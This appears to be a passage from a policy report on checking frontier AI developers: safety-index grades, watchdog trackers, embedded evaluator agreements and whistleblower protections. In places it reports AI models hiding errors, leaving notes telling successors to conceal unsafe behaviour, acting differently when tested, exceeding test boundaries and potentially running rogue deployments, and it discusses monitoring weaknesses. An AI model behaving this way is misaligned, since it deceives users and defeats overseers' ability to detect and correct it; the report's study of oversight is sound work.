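| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
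| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

Anthropic's overall grade of C+ is the highest in the index. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering it counts directly toward a company's grade, as one of the ten indicators for information sharing, though careful companies may also be more open.

That single indicator could decide a company's rank. Each reviewer chooses how to weight the indicators within a domain. Suppose one reviewer weights all ten information-sharing indicators equally and gives Alibaba 0 for ignoring the survey. If Alibaba had answered and earned a 4.0, its information-sharing grade from that reviewer would have been 4.0 ÷ 10 = 0.4 higher. If every reviewer did the same, its overall score would have risen by 0.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, from 0.87 to 0.94, putting it ahead of Z.ai.

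Changing the weights of the domains could have the same effect. Suppose governance counted twice. The Institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, but if Alibaba's D- stands for 0.8 and Z.ai's F for 0.5, the totals become:

- Alibaba: (6 × 0.87 + 0.8) ÷ 7 = 0.86
- Z.ai: (6 × 0.88 + 0.5) ÷ 7 = 0.83

Anthropic's first place is much more secure. OpenAI beats Anthropic only in risk assessment, where both have a C+, so for OpenAI to come first, that domain would need more than half of the total weight. Readers can trust only the large gaps in the index.

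### Other ratings and trackers

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates only safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its method, which applies 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of 12 companies. The criteria adapt principles from other high-risk industries and cover how a company identifies risks, evaluates them, treats them and assigns responsibility for them. The ratings measure what a framework commits the company to do, so a company could score well without following its framework. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks, although its reviewers do the scoring. Agreement between the two ratings therefore provides less confirmation than agreement between two independent studies would.

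Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe the way they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. The first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies, and the best results were between 47 and 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Scores fell in the latest edition, from December 2025, which covers 13 companies. But the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so the fall does not prove that companies disclosed less.

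Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own transparency reports, and the Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six. These six included Anthropic, which has the best grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index. The two indices measure different kinds of transparency. The Stanford index examines how a company builds its model, while the Safety Index gives credit for reporting incidents and supporting safety regulation.

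Raters and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores before then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

Trackers follow particular commitments instead of calculating a score. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' published policies, and the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs a site called Watchtower that lists changes to safety policies and alleged violations. Trackers become outdated if no one maintains them. When the Future of Life Institute published its July index, two respected trackers by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, had not been updated since September 2025.

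The Midas Project's own account, by Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives two examples of what a tracker can catch:

- In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
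- Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had done additional ones.

Assessing the xAI case required only two published numbers and a date. In the Google case, the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think was running on a new, unannounced model because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, but the group could not confirm this from outside the company.

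### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework can also be breaking the law. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of such a breach (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The group compared two of OpenAI's documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards that a model needs when it reaches a "High" level of ability in cybersecurity. One is protection against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment". The entry includes no further condition, but according to the description of the risk in the next column, a model could get round OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human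 direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated a new coding model as High in cybersecurity because the company could not rule out that level of ability. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's requirements for a safeguards report. A note in the card called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

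Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the wording was clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from before the dispute, had also concluded that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project has the stronger reading of the text, though OpenAI's has some support, since the framework calls the safeguards "guidelines" and mentions autonomy in the description of the risk. But the framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. That makes a lack of autonomy a way to meet the requirement, and it would be odd if it also removed the requirement.

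It is harder to judge whether the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' opinions. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex produce new findings after tens of hours of work. This does not prove that the model could run a cyberattack unaided, and only someone with access to OpenAI's internal tests could settle the question.

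The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI did not seek penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project had found a possible violation within days and at little cost, but it had no right to a reasoned answer from the state.

OpenAI promised to make its narrower meaning explicit in future versions of the framework, and SB 53 allows developers to revise their frameworks. A watchdog that finds a breach may therefore lead the developer to weaken the commitment in its framework. This is still better than an unnoticed breach, because the public can see the change.

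After the Hugging Face attack, the same two groups argued that the models involved appeared to have reached the framework's higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders could again cite the rule and ask whether it applied, but only OpenAI had the evidence to determine that.

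### What public information leaves out

Ratings depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It does not score how well companies protect model weights from theft, for example, because they rarely publish this information. A low grade may mean a company is careless or only that it is secretive. For the same reason, a business choosing an AI model should not treat a company's grade as a safety certificate, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out.

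A company can earn good grades for detailed safety documents that do not legally bind it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is detailed but voluntary. The other, published to comply with SB 53, is much less detailed and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the best grade for safety frameworks, citing features of the voluntary policy. A rater could correct for this by scoring the legally binding document separately.

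The choice of indicators also reflects the rater's views. The AI Safety Index gives companies credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, but someone running a careful company could still oppose the ban. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which criticised OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A company with a poor grade could use this connection to dismiss the result, although the connection does not make her grades wrong and the Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest.

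Even reviewers with the same evidence can disagree. Some found too little information to judge how DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai treat whistleblowers, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a D reflects agreement or an average of Bs and Fs. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

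### Whether ratings change conduct

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and there is some evidence that it increases disclosure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had responded to earlier surveys, did not.

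The evidence on conduct is less encouraging. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all weakened or dropped promises to pause development while the index was grading them, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the EU, so the laws may be the reason. Nobody knows how the companies would have behaved without the index.

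Research on other industries suggests that ratings can work but may also distort behaviour. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania introduced public report cards on heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals became more selective about whom they operated on, and sicker patients had worse results.

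A developer could similarly protect its record by avoiding tests it expects a model to fail, or by interpreting results generously. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements. Raters can reduce this incentive by giving credit for publishing bad results and marking a missing test as a failure.

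## Giving independent evaluators access inside the developer

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex stayed open because the evidence about the model's autonomy was inside OpenAI. An evaluator who can see such evidence can check a developer's claims without the developer having to publish its secrets. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But evaluators have usually had only a few days, and could do little more than question a model and read its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

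In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies for longer. The evaluators' findings depend on what the company shows them, and the public learns only the findings they are allowed to publish.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

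- **AL1:** evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but know little about how the company built it. This might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2:** evaluators can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and receive substantial information. This might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
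- **AL3:** evaluators have full access to the model's internals, can retrain it for their tests, and receive comprehensive information. This might suit a very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The paper proposes its access levels to fill that gap, since a developer could otherwise call almost any access appropriate.

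These levels are for tests of dangerous abilities. A developer also makes claims about how it trained a model, how its staff use the model and whether it follows its safety framework. The table adds the access an evaluator needs to check those claims.

| What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can check | What the evaluator could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the safeguards stop ordinary misuse | Abilities that the safeguards hide, and any danger before release |
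| An unreleased model, including a version that does not refuse requests | Whether the model can do dangerous things | Abilities that questions alone do not bring out |
| The model's internals | Whether it has hidden abilities or weaknesses | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Training records and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Whether training rewarded deception or taught the model to hide it | What the model does in everyday work |
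| Records of internal use and monitoring | Whether the model has misbehaved inside the company, and whether anyone noticed | Problems that nobody recorded |
| Staff and internal messages | Whether the company keeps its promises, and which records to ask for | Whatever staff do not know or will not discuss |

Evaluators with deeper access still need the simpler tests. For example, an evaluator who reads training records has to test the model as well to find out what it can do.

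Tests of the finished model can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to bypass its safeguards in one out of every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). Records of a million tasks inside the company would contain about 100 cases, although someone would still have to find them.

More testing may not help if the model can tell it is being tested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models may behave differently when they know this. Problems can also appear during training, as OpenAI found when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

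Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators need deep access over a long period. Apollo specialises in scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. It names four claims that every safety case, a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough, must make. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo assess four claims of this kind, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the company's announcement:

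1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not make the model do so.
3. The model has not tried to do so during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, someone could detect the reasoning.

Only the second claim is about testing the model from outside. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires records of internal use. The fourth depends on the company's monitoring systems and on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

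### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR examined what AI models could do inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

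METR combined this material with its own tests, published documents and the results of an exercise inside a developer. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names David Rein as the researcher who worked inside Anthropic, looking for weaknesses a model could exploit.

The main conclusion was that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start what 80,000 Hours calls "minimal rogue deployments". In a rogue deployment, a model works towards its own goals without the company's permission, for example by acquiring computing power. The conclusion does not mean that METR had caught a model doing this, or that a model could keep such an operation going for long.

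METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single new model, and plans to repeat the assessment periodically. This approach covers models that a company uses internally and may never release. A pre-release test would miss the danger from those models.

The companies kept much of the control. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information METR could disclose. Participation was voluntary, and the four participants later ranked highest in the AI Safety Index, so the exercise did not cover the developers with the worst grades. A company that supplies most of the evidence about itself can also leave things out, even if METR asks good questions.

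METR has nevertheless published criticism of a company that gave it access. It reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. METR (2026) also read the unredacted version of another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. This gave readers an outside opinion on whether the text they couldn't see should have been removed.

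An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. This option is valuable because a reassuring result from a weak test may be worse than no result.

### What evaluators ask for

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how companies should treat evaluators who work inside them. More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

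1. **Independence.** Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** A company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are subject to a time limit and protect only certain interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
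4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company does not sue evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and their funding does not disappear because of them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments see, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They can also talk to relevant staff one to one.

The signatories include employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which all evaluate AI models, so some signatories were asking for better terms for their own work. But the first condition also restricts evaluators by ruling out some ways they could earn money from developers.

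The Forum already had a shorter standard, AEF-1, on the minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the feature of the system they are testing, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify when each type of access is necessary. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. AEF-1 is useful even when a company refuses some of what evaluators want, because evaluators can report their conditions against the same list each time, so readers can compare them.

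In October, METR proposed three assessments that it could carry out with developers. They concern different ways in which people could lose control of AI, as METR explains:

- The alignment assessment would analyse incidents inside the company and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.
- The control assessment would ask whether the company's internal AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
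- The assessment of research would measure how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities.

The first proposal addresses a problem that testing the finished model can't solve. If a developer penalises a model whenever it visibly deceives someone, the model may become honest or may become better at hiding its deception, and the finished model could look the same either way. Copies from earlier in training might show which happened.

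METR also wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

### From the September pledges to the agreements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in an essay in September 2026. He committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Employee-like access means access comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessment staff. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's models and how it trains them.

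On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would do the same. He also spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

The negotiations were difficult despite the pledges. In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

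On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR is in the top tier of a system with three levels:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
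- In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.
- In the third, evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has discussed a role for Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents METR's role as a way to be accountable without releasing information that could help criminals or competitors.

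A week later, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, described a pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, before the pledges. Each had sent one researcher. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them, and their devices never left the building. They found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

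OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI removed an important finding.

OpenAI announced its new programme of embedded assessments on 16 November, the day California sued the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the programme also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the American government and AI companies.

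### The agreements compared

The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic and the four at OpenAI. Dashes mark missing information.

| Term | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo | OpenAI: METR | OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI: Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Pledged as ongoing; announced in October 2026 | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December 2026 | — |
| People | Six | Six | — | — | — |
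| Systems | Roughly those that Anthropic's risk assessment teams use; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring systems, for four agreed claims | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
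| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | — |
| Who approves the team | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person | OpenAI chose Goodfire |
| Payment | None | — | None | None; OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment | — |
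| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Right to publish | Yes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with a restriction on what staff say | After redactions | Yes, but no results on internal-only models | Yes, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |
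| Right to describe the limits | Yes, and to dispute redactions | Yes | — | Yes, including refused requests for access | — |
| Appeals | Can object in public | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

Anthropic gave broad access to one organisation, while OpenAI gave narrower access to four. The Forum's conditions call for both breadth and variety. Four evaluators are harder to influence than one, but OpenAI's four mostly cover separate topics. If one is too lenient, the others may have no evidence to contradict it.

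METR's two agreements show how much the terms depend on the developer. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and experiments, but only within one training run and the agreed access. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can teach it to cheat, so the largest run is a sensible place to start. But METR needs OpenAI's agreement to follow a problem into another run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

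Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff will see a handful of models and selected evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that they can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

The rule on internal-only models could make Transluce's public report misleading. If Transluce found that two released models were honest but an internal one deceived its users, the public report could describe only the two honest models. Transluce would give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but outsiders would not know about the deception.

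Transluce has secured two useful rights in return. First, it can publish every request for access that OpenAI refused and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. Second, it can take its concerns directly to the safety committee, but only if raising them with its contact at OpenAI and then escalating them has not been enough. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

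OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is hard to enforce because Apollo cannot judge why OpenAI withheld a document it has never seen.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or a rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

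Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to oversight.

### Why the companies limit access

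The companies give three main reasons for these limits: trade secrets, security and the absence of a settled standard.

Some of the information that developers keep from competitors is also relevant to safety, and a person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Model architecture, which even METR cannot see at Anthropic, is an example. Competitors would like to know it, but it can also affect how much of a model's reasoning appears in the text that monitors read. Evaluators also often work for several developers and could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

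The companies can deal with much of this through rules on publication and conflicts of interest, such as the "cool off periods" for evaluators in OpenAI's programme. These rules protect secrets after an evaluator has seen them, so they harm an assessment less than withholding the evidence does. Where redactions are necessary, the developer could send the full report to a regulator bound to keep it confidential. At present, full reports go to the developer or to a committee of its foundation's board.

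Security is a stronger reason for caution. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Evaluators are also targets. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

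METR has tried to address such concerns by restricting which programs can run on its computers, encrypting certain sensitive material and monitoring for unauthorised access (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Charnock and colleagues suggest further safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an evaluator opens, and rooms for reading documents on site. Developers can also let evaluators study a model's internals through a controlled interface, without giving them a copy of the model.

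These measures take staff time and cannot remove the risk completely. But security is mainly a reason to control devices, buildings and personnel. It is a much weaker reason for OpenAI to restrict Apollo to four claims, or to stop Transluce from saying in general terms whether an internal model deceived anyone.

OpenAI's third argument is that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It says it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and help establish best practices. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, since neither side has much experience of this work. But AEF-1, the Forum's five conditions and METR's proposals all existed when OpenAI announced its agreements, and Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier without waiting for an industry standard.

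Critics therefore focus on how the programme differs from Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replies that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

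Mowshowitz takes a more moderate view. He welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. This seems right, since Transluce says much the same about its own access. Altman can still meet his commitment if the second phase is much broader.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Broad access does not make an evaluator independent. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges argued that METR was too close to the company and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

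METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges believes the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw because of these conflicts. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence that the ties have not silenced it. But one critical review does not rule out that METR is gentler on other matters or avoids some questions altogether.

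Every agreement has the problem of too few staff. Apollo's six people will have about 24 person-months inside OpenAI, compared with about six person-weeks for METR and Redwood's summer pilot. That is a large improvement, but a frontier developer produces far more records than six people can read. Mother Jones notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

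Gyges's point about authority is the most important for anyone designing a permanent role. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. A bank inspector works for the state, and the bank cannot send the inspector away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR can publish a finding that Anthropic broke a promise, but it cannot make the company correct the problem, and it cannot guarantee that it will be back the following year.

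METR has some protection because Anthropic would face criticism if it expelled METR after such a public pledge. A small evaluator whose contract expires has less protection. A law could require large developers to host evaluators, set the minimum access evaluators receive, and let developers end an appointment only for stated reasons. It would also cover companies that have not volunteered.

The new agreements have had little time to produce results. METR lists a second risk assessment exercise, covering August to October 2026. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development, which has raised concern about AI systems that could build their successors. For their own reports, the evaluators at OpenAI will depend partly on employees who know where to look. But if an employee not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must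 inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee.

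## Protecting employees who inform outsiders

Evaluators and other outsiders can learn some facts about a developer only from its employees. In 2024, former OpenAI staff alleged that the company had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures. Nobody could have discovered such a breach by questioning the model.

Employees who pass on such information can lose their jobs. Legal protection depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell, and it is weakest when they report something dangerous but legal. Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco learns that a planned model will do most of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. The researcher fears that the model could escape the company's control unnoticed, but no law forbids the design.

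### Reporting a lawful danger in California

SB 53 protects this kind of warning only if it comes from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher probably qualifies, but a colleague who designs the model might not. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundary unclear. A broad reading would include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team.

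SB 53 does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Early drafts covered both contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators narrowed the bill in September 2025, and that a co-sponsor said AI companies had raised concerns about trade secrets.

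The researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A model's escape from the developer's control counts only above the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in Illinois's SB 315. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets employees report a danger before it causes harm, although the San Francisco Public Press reads it as protecting most reports only after someone has been hurt. Employees still have to estimate the harm from something that has never happened, which may deter them from reporting.

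They can take the warning to:

- the state Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a manager with authority over them
- another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates and inform directors of the reports every quarter.

If the developer retaliates, the researcher can sue. Once they show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief before the trial and award legal fees to a researcher who wins. The Labor Commissioner can fine the developer only $10,000, so the lawsuit is the main deterrent.

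Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected legal violations, including breaches of SB 53, but not reports of dangers that involve no violation. Even a protected warning may achieve nothing because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when the developer has broken no law.

### The European rules

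The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, former staff, contractors, board members and shareholders, as well as their colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Protection for relatives would matter in San Francisco, where both spouses often work in AI.

To be protected, employees need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it is not strictly unlawful. A danger alone is not enough, but ignoring a serious one could itself breach the AI Act's duties on systemic risk.

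Employees can report internally, to a national authority or to the AI Office, in any order. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Employees can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

If employees show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must show that it had another good reason for its decision. The researcher in San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel, but probably could not rely on the directive to challenge a dismissal under a Californian employment contract.

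### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees and contractors in the United States a federal right to report AI dangers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to a committee that day, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no later action. It was still a bill in July 2026, when the paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposed amendments.

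The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, to Congress, federal officials or a supervisor with authority to act. A successful claimant could get their job back and receive double back pay and compensation.

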